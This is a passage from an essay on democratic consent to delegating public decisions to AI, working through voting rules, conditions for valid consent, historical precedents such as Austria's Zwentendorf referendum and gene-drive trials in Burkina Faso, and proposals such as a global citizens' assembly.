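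Suppose the county thinks its three delegations have an 80% chance of turning out well, for a gain of 100, and a 20% chance of turning out badly, for a loss of 300. If it can reverse the decisions after seeing the harm, the loss is only 30. Waiting a year reduces the gain from 100 to 90.

| | Can't take the decisions back | Can take them back |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate now | 80 − 60 = 20 | 80 − 6 = 74 |
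| Wait, learn the answer, delegate only if it is good | 72 | 72 |
| Wait, learn nothing, delegate anyway | 72 − 60 = 12 | 72 − 6 = 66 |

If the county can't take the decisions back, waiting is by far the best choice, as long as the county learns something in the meantime. If it learns nothing, it loses something by waiting and still faces the same risk. If the decisions are easy to take back, the county does slightly better by going ahead at once. The numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree about the risks can still disagree about whether to wait.

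Collingridge's dilemma is particularly severe for combined outcomes. The hospital can try its software on a few hundred patients and learn much about surgery. But no small trial can show what happens when people no longer make a county's important decisions, because that happens only once most organisations have delegated. Residents who voted before then would be guessing, and by the time they could see the effects, the caseworkers might be gone.

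Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover and correct cheaply, rather than try to predict better or hold the vote sooner. In the table, following this advice means paying to move from the left column to the right, a move worth 54 to a county that delegates now.

### "Who elected you and Sam Altman?"

The best-known exchange on this subject took place on *60 Minutes* in November 2025, a year before the dispute of November 2026. Anderson Cooper put the question to Amodei, who answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." Fortune (2025) reports that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and people making these decisions, and gave this as one reason for supporting regulation. Some critics thought the answer served his interests. The full headline of Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) ends by describing that regulation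 as "the Kind Anthropic Can Afford". If the critics are right, incumbents can gain from rules that regulate AI as well as from rules against it.

The admission was in the news again on 30 November 2026, when *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (Bolt, 2026) presented Amodei as explaining why voters shouldn't decide AI's future. That goes further than his answer to Cooper. In his own statements that month, he supported a democratic say, at least in governing AI. He replied to Axios that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", as Castro reports. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that on the 30th he published an essay with five principles for AI legislation, in which he warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. He seems to think that companies nobody elected may build AI as long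 as elected governments can set the rules.

Lovely objects that if AI is as transformative as Amodei believes, a democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build it at all. He isn't impressed by consultations such as the one in which about 1,000 Americans helped to revise the principles Anthropic trains Claude on, because the company decides what to do with their answers. He asked Amodei whether any country's public would vote for a technology designed to replace its labour, or would allow AI to improve itself without limit.

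He also argues that the public would get its say after the decision that matters most if two of Amodei's predictions are right. In September, Amodei told CBS that some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments might be the right direction, but would be "the work of years". Amodei has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

Lovely's standard would also have ruled out the steam engine, unless one of the four differences sets AI apart. He compares Amodei to an entrepreneur who builds the first nuclear weapon and is merely open to governments having a say. The real bomb is an awkward precedent for both men. An elected government controlled it from the start, but most members of Congress didn't know they were paying for it, and voters had no say in whether to build it. Congress didn't debate who should control atomic energy until 1946, after Hiroshima.

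A vote on whether to build more powerful AI would also leave much of the county's problem unsolved. If the public said no, the hospital, the bank and the housing office could still delegate to existing systems. If it said yes, voters might want AI to cure diseases but still want people to decide who gets a flat.

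## Whose consent would be needed, and what would make it valid?

Any vote on AI needs a list of eligible voters. The county's residents could vote on the list first, but they would need to know who may take part in that earlier vote, which raises the same problem again. Philosophers call this the *boundary problem*. As Miller (2020) explains in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, it seems to follow that a democracy with limited membership can't be "democratic all the way down".

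Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, uses Northern Ireland as an example of a dispute over who should vote. A unionist would let a United Kingdom referendum settle its status, while an Irish nationalist would call those boundaries a kind of gerrymandering, and both could be committed democrats. The political theorist Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democratic theory can't resolve such disputes. Arrhenius replies that democracy can be an ideal of who ought to have influence as well as a method of voting. We can use that ideal to judge which of the available electorates comes closest to it, even if no election could ever follow it exactly. So the county doesn't have to hold a vote on who its voters should be, but it does need a reason for choosing them.

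### Swiss controllers in German airspace

Three common answers give different results when one country automates a service that people use abroad. Air traffic controllers in Zurich direct aircraft over part of southern Germany as well as over Switzerland. Suppose the Swiss let an AI system take over the controllers' job.

The *all-affected principle* is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Arrhenius supports it with a hypothetical referendum in which Americans choose between a nuclear test in Nevada, where the fallout would harm Americans, and one near the Mexican border, where it would harm only Mexicans. If only Americans vote, the border site wins, which is plainly wrong.

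Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether "affected" means people whom a decision actually affects, probably affects or might possibly affect. The first reading makes the right to vote depend on the result. If the Swiss vote to keep human controllers, nothing changes, so nobody is affected and nobody should have voted. Robert Goodin therefore argued in 2007 for a very broad version of the principle, which he restates in *Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011). It includes everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda, so nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything.

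People with no stake in a decision can change its outcome even if they vote at random. Goodin thinks including them does no harm, because their votes will cancel out. But suppose 1,000 people have a stake and favour a proposal by 550 to 450, while a million others vote at random. The random votes will usually give one side a lead of several hundred by chance, more than the lead of 100 among those with a stake. The side that the affected people prefer then wins only about 54% of the time. Goodin's argument works better if people with no stake don't vote.

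Miller's deeper objection is that having a great deal at stake in a decision doesn't entitle someone to a vote on it. A job candidate is entitled to fair consideration, but nobody thinks she should sit on the selection committee. The same goes for Ruth and the decision about her own flat, though she may have a better claim to a say in the rules that apply to everybody's flats.

The *all-subjected principle* gives the vote to people who have to obey a decision. Miller prefers it to the all-affected principle because being ruled exposes people to domination, and a vote gives them some protection. It covers fewer people, though perhaps not as few as its supporters hope. Goodin pointed out in 2016 that states now claim to punish terrorism and drug trafficking wherever they happen, so almost anyone could be subject to almost any state. Miller replies that being ruled counts only when it actually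 shapes someone's life, and that states should stop making laws with such a wide reach. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) suggest treating the all-subjected principle as one part of the all-affected principle, which they think is needed to supplement it anyway.

The third answer is that *governments consent for their citizens*, as they do when they sign treaties. This is how countries settle most matters between them.

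| Person | All-affected | All-subjected | Consent by the Swiss and German governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss citizen who never flies | Yes, she helps to pay for it | Yes, Swiss law rules her | Yes, through the Swiss government |
| Spanish pilot crossing the area | Yes | Yes in the strict sense, since he must follow instructions, but only briefly | No, unless they also ask Spain |
| German who lives under the route | Yes | No, the system gives her no orders | Yes, through the German government |
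| Farmer in Peru | Only on Goodin's broad version | No | No |

Every column has at least one entry that looks wrong. It seems odd that the pilot has a claim to a vote while the woman living under his flight path doesn't. Giving every affected German a vote could also be odd, since there are about nine Germans for every Swiss. Consent by governments avoids both results, but it can leave out the people with most to lose. In 2002 two aircraft under Zurich's control collided over the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board, 69 of them on a Russian airliner. Russia had no part in the arrangement that put Swiss controllers in charge of that airspace. A German court held in 2006 that Germany had never validly transferred the task to Switzerland, so even the two governments' consent was defective.

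The validity of consent by governments also depends on how well they represent their people. An unelected ruler can sign a treaty for people who have never had a say in their government. And if each state has one vote, Tuvalu's roughly ten thousand people count for as much as India's 1.4 billion.

Miller proposes that democrats consider changing where a decision applies and which matters a body may decide, as well as who votes. For example, Germany could take back the airspace instead of Germans getting votes in Switzerland. That is often the simpler fix, but it won't work for the combined outcome of delegations everywhere, because no jurisdiction could take that outcome back. The two principles would include nearly the same people in that case, though. If AI systems came to make most important decisions in most countries, almost everyone would be both affected by and subject to those decisions.

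### People who aren't born yet

Future people are affected too, and they can't vote on any principle. Engin and colleagues base their *generational consent argument* on this. They argue that legitimate authority has to be traceable to the people it governs. Those who will live under today's digital systems have had no part in choosing them, so a system designed only around present preferences governs them without their consent. Under a companion argument about *foreclosure*, this matters more when a decision is hard for later people to undo. For example, once a government has built its benefits system around particular software, later voters may be unable to change it, though they never agreed to it.

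Taken literally, the argument proves too much, because it would also rule out the laws, borders and sewers that every generation inherits without choosing. If the county refuses to delegate anything, it also makes a choice for its residents' grandchildren, who may wish it had delegated, and no one alive today can obtain their consent to either course.

Perhaps somebody could speak for future generations. Goodin considers guardians, like those who act for young children, and finds that the idea works for a generation or two and then weakens. If everyone has two children, a person alive today will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation. (Goodin gives 256, but ten doublings make 1,024, which strengthens his argument.) Nobody can be expected to feel a parent's concern for a thousand strangers, each of whom has about a thousand other ancestors from the same generation as that person. Goodin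 would rather give governments duties to future generations, perhaps with a commissioner to complain when they break them. Wales has had such a commissioner since 2016, who can review and advise public bodies but can't overrule them.

The more useful part of Goodin's argument is its claim that one electorate may not bind the next, because whatever entitles the first to govern itself also entitles the second. Each generation should be legally free to make its own laws and, as far as possible, able to do so in practice. Present voters can't get their grandchildren's agreement, but they can avoid decisions that their grandchildren would be unable to reject.

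### When the voting rules disagree

Once the electorate is fixed, it still needs a rule for turning votes into a decision. For example, a hundred voters in three regions might vote on two motions. Motion A would let AI set the ferry timetable, and Motion B would let it choose which roads to repair first.

| Votes in favour | Motion A: ferries | Motion B: roads |
|---|---|---|
| Coast (60 voters) | 54 | 33 |
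| Hills (25 voters) | 11 | 14 |
| Islands (15 voters) | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 70 | 55 |
| Simple majority | Passes | Passes |
| Two-thirds majority | Passes | Fails |
| Majority in every region | Fails | Passes |
| Unanimity | Fails | Fails |

A two-thirds rule would approve the ferries and reject the roads, while a regional rule would do the opposite. The regional rule protects the islanders, who depend on the ferries and whom the coast can easily outvote. It also lets eight islanders block something that the other 92 people want. Switzerland uses a version of the regional rule for constitutional changes, which need a majority of both voters and cantons. In November 2020, 50.7% of Swiss voters backed a proposal to make companies liable for abuses abroad, but it failed because most cantons rejected it.

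Goodin thinks supermajorities suit "big decisions" such as changing a constitution, and handing much of a society's decision-making to AI seems to qualify. But a high threshold favours whatever happens when the motion fails. Suppose 60 of the hundred voters want people to keep making the final decisions. If delegation needs a two-thirds vote to go ahead, the 40 in favour are too few and it stops. If delegation goes ahead unless two thirds vote to stop it, the 60 against are too few and it continues, even though most voters oppose it. The second case is closer to the present situation, because organisations delegate without any general vote. A supermajority rule would protect human control only if the law first required permission to delegate.

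One could also give more weight to people with more at stake. Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, writes this as a formula. A decision is authorised if

(stakes of those who consent) ÷ (stakes of everyone affected) ≥ *θ*

where *θ* is a threshold between 0 and 1. If *θ* is 1, everyone with a stake has to agree and the weights stop mattering. Farzulla regards only this case as consent in the full sense, and treats majority and supermajority rules as relaxations of it.

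Enclosure shows that the formula's result depends on how stakes are measured. Parliament in effect used this formula with land value as the stake, so the landless families' objections counted for nothing. Farzulla acknowledges this danger and says that anyone who uses the formula must defend their choice of who counts as affected and how they measure stakes. For AI, a company might measure stakes by money invested and a hospital by patients treated, and these measures would produce different electorates.

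### Equal say instead of everyone's consent

Full consent in Farzulla's sense can't be obtained for anything that affects the whole world. Even if only one person in a million refused, that would be more than 8,000 people. About 130 million babies are born each year without having agreed to anything, and some adults are too ill to be asked. If one person could veto a change, everyone else would have to stay in the existing arrangement, which nobody voted for either.

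Many defenders of democracy therefore don't base its authority on consent. The philosopher Thomas Christiano starts from the fact that people disagree about what justice requires. If one group imposes its view, the others can see that their judgement counts for less. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (Christiano, 2011), he argues that a society has to treat its members as equals in a way that each of them can see. An equal say in common decisions does this, even for people who lose the vote. A resident who votes against automating the housing office and loses hasn't consented to it, but she has been treated as an equal, and on Christiano's view that gives her a reason to accept the result.

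Christiano holds that giving people an equal say lends an assembly's decisions authority because it treats them as equals. If the assembly clearly violates basic democratic or liberal rights, it no longer does so, and he holds that its decision then has no authority at all. For example, a law that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two would be void even if everyone else supported it.

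By that reasoning, a majority couldn't validly give AI the final say on all legislation permanently, because afterwards nobody would have a say. Everyone would be equal in that respect, but Christiano also thinks people have a basic interest in having their own judgement of justice respected, and this arrangement would respect nobody's judgement.

His theory gives less guidance on who should have the equal say. He thinks the justice of democracy is clearest when people have roughly equal stakes, as they do in a "common world" where nearly all of each person's basic interests are tied up with everyone else's. He believes many modern states are common worlds. German villagers and Swiss taxpayers, however, don't have roughly equal stakes in air traffic. People's stakes in the combined outcome might be closer to equal than their stakes in most international questions, but the outcome would still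 matter much more to a claims clerk than to someone living off a large estate.

### Five conditions

Even with the right electorate and a fair rule, a yes can be worthless. Consent to surgery is a helpful model here, because doctors and courts have spent a long time working out when a patient's signature counts. The patient or someone entitled to act for her must agree to a particular operation, knowing the main risks, when she could have said no, and she can change her mind before it starts. Adapted to collective decisions, this gives five conditions:

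1. A body entitled to decide gives the consent.
2. It consents to a definite proposal.
3. It has adequate information.
4. It has a real option to refuse.
5. It can later take the permission back.

The first condition is needed because the power to do something doesn't include the right to do it. Farzulla separates the two by asking which procedure actually selects the outcome, and then whether the people affected authorised that procedure. A company that releases a model plainly has the power to make that decision, whether or not the people affected authorised it to.

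No such body exists for humanity. Critics of the condition can object that it makes consent to the combined outcome impossible, and that delegation will continue in the meantime. This is a serious problem, but it doesn't justify counting the wrong body's consent. A stranger can't sign a patient's consent form just because the family is hard to reach. Existing bodies can decide parts of the question. The county council can speak for the county's offices, and a national legislature for much more.

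With a *definite proposal*, the people who interpret a vote cannot decide for themselves what it meant. In 2016 British voters chose by 52% to 48% to leave the European Union, without choosing what should replace membership. In March 2019 the House of Commons voted on eight possible ways forward and rejected them all. Each side claimed to know what the voters had wanted, but none could prove it from the ballot paper.

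AI changes so fast that a precise proposal may be out of date before the vote is over. Permission for one version of a system is weak evidence of consent to its successor, and a vote on every update would be unreasonable. Legislatures deal with similar problems by setting a purpose and leaving the details to officials. That seems acceptable for AI as long as the proposal specifies who decides what and for how long, even if it doesn't specify the software.

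*Adequate information* matters because people can't agree to what they don't know about. If the hospital reports only that its system makes fewer mistakes, residents won't learn that the remaining mistakes fall mostly on one group of patients, or that the surgeons who used to set the order have left.

The strongest objection to this standard is that voters never meet it. Few people read party manifestos, and a strict test of knowledge would invalidate nearly every election in history. It would also give experts a way to dismiss any result they dislike. Collingridge's dilemma also means that the most relevant information doesn't exist yet. A modest version of the standard survives these objections because it requires the people making the proposal to disclose what they know and admit what they don't, without testing voters' knowledge. Similarly, a patient can validly agree to an experimental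 treatment if her doctor tells her that it is experimental.

### Consent with your back to the wall

A real option to refuse matters more than the other conditions, because so many delegations become hard to resist. Hume's sleeping passenger had no such option, and a yes vote can't show whether the voters had one. Farzulla notes that a yes vote looks the same whether the voter is enthusiastic, reluctant, or choosing between only unacceptable options.

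However, people often give valid consent when refusing would be terrible. Someone with a burst appendix may die without surgery, but nobody thinks this invalidates her consent. If she can consent, perhaps a housing office with no other workable way to allocate flats can too.

Whether consent is valid when the alternative is bad depends in large part on who made it bad. We would feel differently about a patient's consent to an appendectomy if the surgeon had caused the appendix to burst. When an office dismisses its caseworkers and then asks residents to approve software because there are no caseworkers, it relies on a shortage that it created. If the shortage has another cause, such as fewer people wanting the job, the residents' consent is more like the patient's. In either case, the proposal should explain what will happen if residents refuse, and someone should already have set aside the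 money for it.

### Permission that can be taken back

The argument for *revocability* goes back to John Stuart Mill, who thought that a person can't validly sell himself into slavery, because respect for his freedom to choose can't justify a choice to give up all later ones. Goodin applies this to whole peoples. He accepts that a country can hand some of its powers to a larger body such as the European Union, provided that this body is accountable to the country's people, among others, because otherwise they would no longer govern themselves.

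Anthropic expects to widen what AI systems may do on their own as trust in them grows, according to the constitution it published in January 2026 to describe the character and behaviour it wants its model Claude to have. It regards granting AI irrevocable, high-stakes power as a substantially further step that calls for extreme caution, and it wants to avoid making such decisions now wherever possible. That falls short of a promise never to make them. The constitution is also a company's statement about its own intentions, and most organisations that delegate to AI have made no such statement.

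Critics of this condition can point out that many valid decisions are permanent, such as a patient's decision to have her appendix removed. Some promises are useful because people can't break them. Suppose two hostile states agree to let an AI system verify that neither is building certain weapons. If either state can switch the system off at any time, the other has little reason to trust the agreement.

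The appendix example confuses an irreversible act with permanent authority. The operation is irreversible, but the surgeon gets no lasting authority over the patient, who can choose another doctor the next day. The condition concerns authority, so it allows irreversible acts and forbids only the permanent loss of the power to decide. The arms treaty is a harder case. It might need a notice period of several years, which would keep it revocable but prevent a sudden exit. If even that defeated the treaty's purpose, the two states would have to choose between a safer agreement and one that their successors could leave. I don't think the condition alone can settle that choice.

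### Two motions

The conditions are easiest to judge using example ballot motions. Suppose one motion is "Do you approve of AI?" and another is: "From January 2028 to December 2029, the housing office may let an AI system take the final decision on who gets each public flat. The office will publish the system's known errors every three months and keep enough caseworkers to take the work back. The permission ends unless the council renews it."

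| Condition | "Do you approve of AI?" | Two-year permission for housing |
|---|---|---|
| Body entitled to decide | Unclear, since it names no decision | The council, if the law lets it delegate this power |
| Definite proposal | No | Yes |
| Adequate information | Nobody can say which facts are relevant | Yes, if the office publishes its trials and their limits first |
| Real option to refuse | A no would change nothing in particular | Yes, while the caseworkers are still there |
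| Revocability | There is nothing to revoke | Yes, if the office keeps its promise about staff |

A yes vote on the first motion would not amount to permission. Maya might vote yes because of her chatbot, and a neighbour might vote no because of autonomous weapons, even though they agree about both. Even if 90% voted yes, a government could claim they had approved almost anything. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that a people has no single will for a poll to discover, and that what looks like the public's view depends partly on the procedure that produced it. They think the results of such procedures can serve as a compass but shouldn't bind anyone.

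The second motion is much better because a resident can tell what she is permitting and when the permission ends. If the council adopts it after a fair debate, that seems to be sufficient consent as far as housing is concerned.

### Why the second motion needs a companion

Even a careful permission for housing covers only housing, and the hospital and the bank could each obtain an equally careful one. As Ana, Ben and Cleo's votes showed, three approvals can add up to something that none of the voters wanted. An expiry date doesn't always solve this, because residents sometimes can't take back one of the three approvals when it comes up for renewal, even if nobody has lost any skills.

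A resident might gain 2 from each area that AI handles, but lose 10 once AI makes the final decisions in two or more.

| Areas where AI takes the final decision | Value to her |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| One | 2 |
| Two | 4 − 10 = −6 |
| Three | 6 − 10 = −4 |

She would like AI to handle exactly one of the three areas. Suppose it already handles all three, and the permissions expire in different years. When housing comes up, she can renew it and stay at −4, or end it and fall to −6. She votes to renew, and she faces the same choice about surgery the next year, and then about credit. She votes honestly each time with full information, and every permission has an end date, but she never gets back to the arrangement she wants. If her neighbours feel the same, all three permissions could be properly renewed for decades.

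She can escape this only if somebody also asks her, alongside the renewal, in how many of the three areas AI may take the final decision at the same time. She would answer "one", and the council could then let two of the permissions lapse together. This second question must also meet the five conditions, so it needs a definite number or list, information about the other delegations, and a date on which residents can answer it again.

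Counting areas is crude because surgery matters more than parking permits, and because an organisation could merge two areas into one to stay under the limit. Naming the functions that people must keep would be better than setting a number, although residents would then have to agree on which ones matter most.

Another problem is who may ask. The county council can give permission for its own housing office, but it may have no authority over a bank's loans or a hospital that answers to the national government. Miller gives the example of Oxford City Council, which can decide about the city's rubbish collection but not its health services. A council entitled to answer the first question may therefore not be entitled to answer the second. For services that cross borders, like the control tower in Zurich, even a national legislature's jurisdiction would be too small.

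## Which procedures could obtain that consent?

Governments and scientists have occasionally sought public permission before using a technology, and their experience is useful for judging the procedures now proposed for AI. Each procedure has to meet the same five conditions as the two motions: a body entitled to consent, a definite proposal, adequate information, a real option to refuse, and the ability to revoke consent later.

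### Austria's vote on a finished power station

Austria's parliament ordered a nuclear power station in the 1960s with no votes against. By 1978 the plant at Zwentendorf was ready. It had cost 5.2 billion schillings, and large crowds had marched against it. hdgö's *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*, a history from an Austrian museum, recounts that Chancellor Bruno Kreisky tried to win over individual opposition members of parliament, failed, and pushed for a referendum instead. A majority of the National Council, the lower house, can put a law to the voters, as Austria-Forum's *Volksabstimmung* explains. Voters decided whether a law on the peaceful use of nuclear energy, which would allow Zwentendorf to start up, should take effect.

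Turnout was 64.1%. The no side won by 1,606,777 votes to 1,576,709, a margin of 30,068 in a country with five million registered voters. The conservation group Naturschutzbund says the government had taken a clear yes for granted. The plant never opened, and in December parliament banned nuclear fission for Austria's energy supply.

This vote came close to meeting all five conditions. The constitution entitled the voters to decide, the question concerned a particular law, and a no vote had a definite, though expensive, effect. Both sides had campaigned for years, so voters had heard the arguments. A later parliament could have lifted the ban, and hdgö reports that Kreisky and his successors explored ways to start the plant until the Chernobyl disaster in 1986.

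The weak point was Kreisky's hint that he might resign if he lost. It encouraged his opponents to campaign harder, and some people may have voted on the chancellor instead of the reactor. (He stayed, and won the next election.)

Austria had planned three nuclear plants, but the ballot covered only one. Voters rejected the plant, and parliament then made their answer a rule for all three. The county has no step like this. A yes would have been harder to interpret, since people who accepted one plant might not have wanted three.

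### A consensus that nobody measured

In December 2015, scientists from several countries met in Washington to discuss *heritable gene editing*, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants can inherit. The organisers said that using it would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". They didn't say who would find out whether such a consensus existed, or how broad it had to be.

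Just over a year later, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials might be acceptable for serious diseases under strict conditions. It wanted public discussion to continue but no longer made consensus a precondition. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Their parents had signed a consent form, but no society had agreed to heritable editing. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. At the scientists' third summit in 2023, the organisers still called heritable editing unacceptable "at this time". By 2025 start-ups were raising money to study it, while professional bodies called for a ten-year moratorium.

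The demand for consensus did some good, because it gave scientists a standard to cite when they condemned He Jiankui. Most countries with a policy on heritable genome editing forbid it, though many of those laws are older than the 2015 statement and so did not result from it. The statement also included no procedure for obtaining consent. If no one can certify that a requirement has been met, cautious people will treat it as a permanent ban and impatient people will ignore it.

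### Four signatures for a village

A *gene drive* is a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population. The research consortium Target Malaria hopes to use gene drives against malaria-carrying mosquitoes. It started in Burkina Faso with modified mosquitoes that had no gene drive, and promised to do nothing without the informed agreement of the people directly affected.

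*Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso* (Pare Toe, Barry et al., 2021) describes how this worked in Bana, a village of about 130 family compounds. Researchers held 35 interviews and 15 group discussions, partly to learn who could speak for the village. They checked a list of representatives with women, young people and minorities, then put it to a meeting of the whole village. They explained the science with pictures and a play, and surveyed people to find out what they had learned. The share of those surveyed who wrongly thought that male mosquitoes transmit malaria fell from 78% in 2014 to 10% by 2019. Auditors, one of them from outside the project, checked the preparations against 49 criteria. Four representatives signed on the village's behalf, and on 1 July 2019 the team released about 6,400 sterile males.

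The village got more help with its decision than most electorates do, and providing it was expensive. Barbosa, Pare Toe and colleagues (2021), in *Engagement and social acceptance in genome editing for human benefit*, put engagement at about 23% of the project's budget in the country, and say that agreeing on a procedure with this one village took over six months. They acknowledge a possible conflict of interest, because the project seeking consent both supplied the information and ran the consultation. Campaigners questioned whether the signatories had the standing to decide for the village and whether they knew enough.

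In July 2025, Target Malaria had permits from the national biosafety and environment agencies to release another strain, again without a gene drive. An ethics committee had approved the release, and the communities had agreed to it. On 11 August the project released about 16,000 mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan. A week later police sealed its laboratories in a raid that scientists called "brutal, humiliating" (Kupferschmidt, 2025, *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*). On 22 August the project was ended by the science ministry, which supervised the agency that had issued the biosafety permit six weeks earlier.

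The villagers could have blocked the release by refusing, but their consent didn't stop the government from overruling them. That isn't wrong in itself, since a village shouldn't be able to commit a whole country to something that spreads, as a working gene drive would. But army officers had run Burkina Faso since a coup in 2022, so the government had no mandate from voters either. It was able to withdraw the permission, but the people who had given it had no part in the decision. The government could also send a team to spray the village with insecticide, though that might achieve little against a gene drive that had already crossed a border.

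### Six procedures for AI

The table shows how well each of six procedures could obtain consent to the combined outcome, so a procedure that works well for one hospital or one model can still do badly.

| Procedure | Entitled body | Definite proposal | Adequate information | Real option to refuse | Revocability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global citizens' assembly | No, unless governments authorise it | Only if someone gives it a precise question | Yes, this is its main strength | Doubtful, since nobody has to obey a no | Yes, if it meets again |
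| Ban until the public accepts superintelligence | Not named | Yes for the ban, no for what follows it | Depends on who asks the public | Yes, the ban stays | Not specified |
| Separate decision on each use | Yes for the use, no for the total | Yes for the use, no for the total | Good on the use, poor on the total | Yes for the use | Yes for the use, if skills survive |
| Public input that a company runs | No | Usually about how a model behaves | Limited | No | Only by the company |
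| Treaty that legislatures ratify | Yes, where voters choose the legislature | Yes | Depends on the debate | Yes, by not ratifying | Yes, if countries can leave |
| Standing review with power to halt | Yes, if a legislature creates it | Yes, a limit on the total | Yes, this is its main job | Yes, while people can still do the work | Partly, since a halt doesn't undo earlier delegations |

### A citizens' assembly for the world

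Landemore and Tang, who see the AI race as a stag hunt, want a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. It would help set the pace of frontier AI and act as a witness that rivals can believe. They argue that the outside evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit can't do this alone, because the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds they apply.

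*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) argues for choosing assembly members by lot. Organisers usually invite a large random group, then draw members from those who accept so that the assembly resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes a version for AI with a core assembly chosen by lot from many countries and community assemblies that people organise for themselves.

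A month before the essay with Tang, Landemore set out a fuller plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and produce a draft within months. Smaller groups would then debate the draft online. Finally, the United Nations would convene a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into the global assembly.

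Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the result would not be enforceable in court, but breaking it would damage a government's reputation. Landemore also expects countries that refuse to take part to lose access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips, and thinks even the United States wouldn't want to risk that. This is the least convincing part of the plan, because American companies design most of the advanced chips and other countries are poorly placed to threaten the United States with exclusion. The Declaration isn't an encouraging model for a fast-moving technology either, because the General Assembly adopted it in 1948 but the two treaties that turned it into binding law didn't take effect until 1976.

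Size is another problem, because each of 100 members would stand for about 82 million people. India would have about 18 members and the United States 4, while Burkina Faso would have roughly a one in four chance of having any. A random sample of 100 usually reflects the majority view when one side has a clear lead. If 60% of people favour a proposal, most of the sample will too in about 97% of draws. If opinion divides as closely as it did over Zwentendorf, the sample will match the majority only about half the time, and even 1,000 members would raise that to only about 60%. These figures leave out the effect of debate, which is the reason for holding an assembly instead of a poll.

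Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that AI tools could involve tens of thousands of people by combining the results of many small discussions. But AI would then be summarising people's views about AI. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 AI models with surveys of people in 88 countries. It found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's and reflected less of the world's moral diversity.

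Assemblies can also produce vague statements. DemocracyNext, which works on citizens' assemblies, points out that an earlier global assembly on climate ended with seven one-sentence statements, one of which called the Paris Agreement "humanity's best chance". A similar statement about AI would fail the second condition as badly as "Do you approve of AI?" After an assembly ends, someone also has to keep pressing for action. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that research on AI and democracy should pay less attention to small assemblies and more to the lasting publics that shape how people act together.

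Even an ideal sample wouldn't have authority over everyone else, just as a hundred patients chosen at random can't consent to an operation for the rest of the hospital. Defenders can reply that a lottery treats people as equals because everyone has the same chance of selection. But only the people selected get a say, and the others can't vote them out.

Ireland solved this by letting its assembly advise and its voters decide. Ninety-nine citizens and a judge considered the country's abortion ban from late 2016, parliament debated their recommendations, and in May 2018 two thirds of voters agreed to lift the ban. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", then weakened or dropped many of them. A global assembly on AI would need someone to decide on its recommendations, as the Irish voters did. No one else has written a good question about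 the combined outcome, so the assembly could usefully draft one until then.

### Who certifies "strong public buy-in"?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a Statement on Superintelligence. More than 100,000 people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably".

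These are nearly the same two conditions as in the gene-editing statement, and neither text specifies who decides when the public has agreed. That decision would most likely fall to whichever government wants to lift the ban, which would have a conflict of interest.

Polls are the cheapest alternative, but a government would have a lot of freedom in choosing which to rely on. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from this year in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. All five found majorities, so they are decent evidence that buy-in is missing in the United States now. They would be much less help if opinion began to turn, because results differed by up to 22 points between differently worded questions, and a government that wanted a yes could choose a poll that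 gave one. Frazier (2026) makes a similar point in his introduction to an interview with Tang in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, describing polls as only broad indicators of how people may judge different proposals.

A referendum would do better, since the law determines who may vote and what counts as winning. It would also raise the question of whether one country's approval is enough, which the Statement leaves open. If Americans voted to lift the ban and Indians voted to keep it, superintelligence built in California would still affect India.

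The Statement has one advantage over most proposals, because its ban stays in place until someone shows that people agree, so silence doesn't count as consent. But the ban covers only superintelligence, so the county could comply fully and still delegate all three kinds of decision to existing systems.

### Deciding one use at a time

*Social choice theory* studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI, looking for every point in an AI system's development where the people it affects could have a say. They begin with authorisation, the decision whether to use AI in a particular setting at all. Later decisions concern the data, how people label it, the type of model, and what the training rewards.

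Ordinary people can take part without becoming engineers. Someone with no view on model architecture may still care whether the system's decisions can be explained, and a regulator or a patients' group could act for her on the technical details. Bachmann and colleagues count everyone a system affects as a stakeholder, including the general public. They accept that some groups should have more weight in some decisions, but want people to set those weights democratically too, perhaps through a council with expert advisers.

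For a single system, this procedure is better than anything the county has now. The residents could refuse the housing software before anyone bought it, which few consultations allow. Social choice theory also provides tests for voting methods, such as whether a method ever chooses an option when everyone prefers another.

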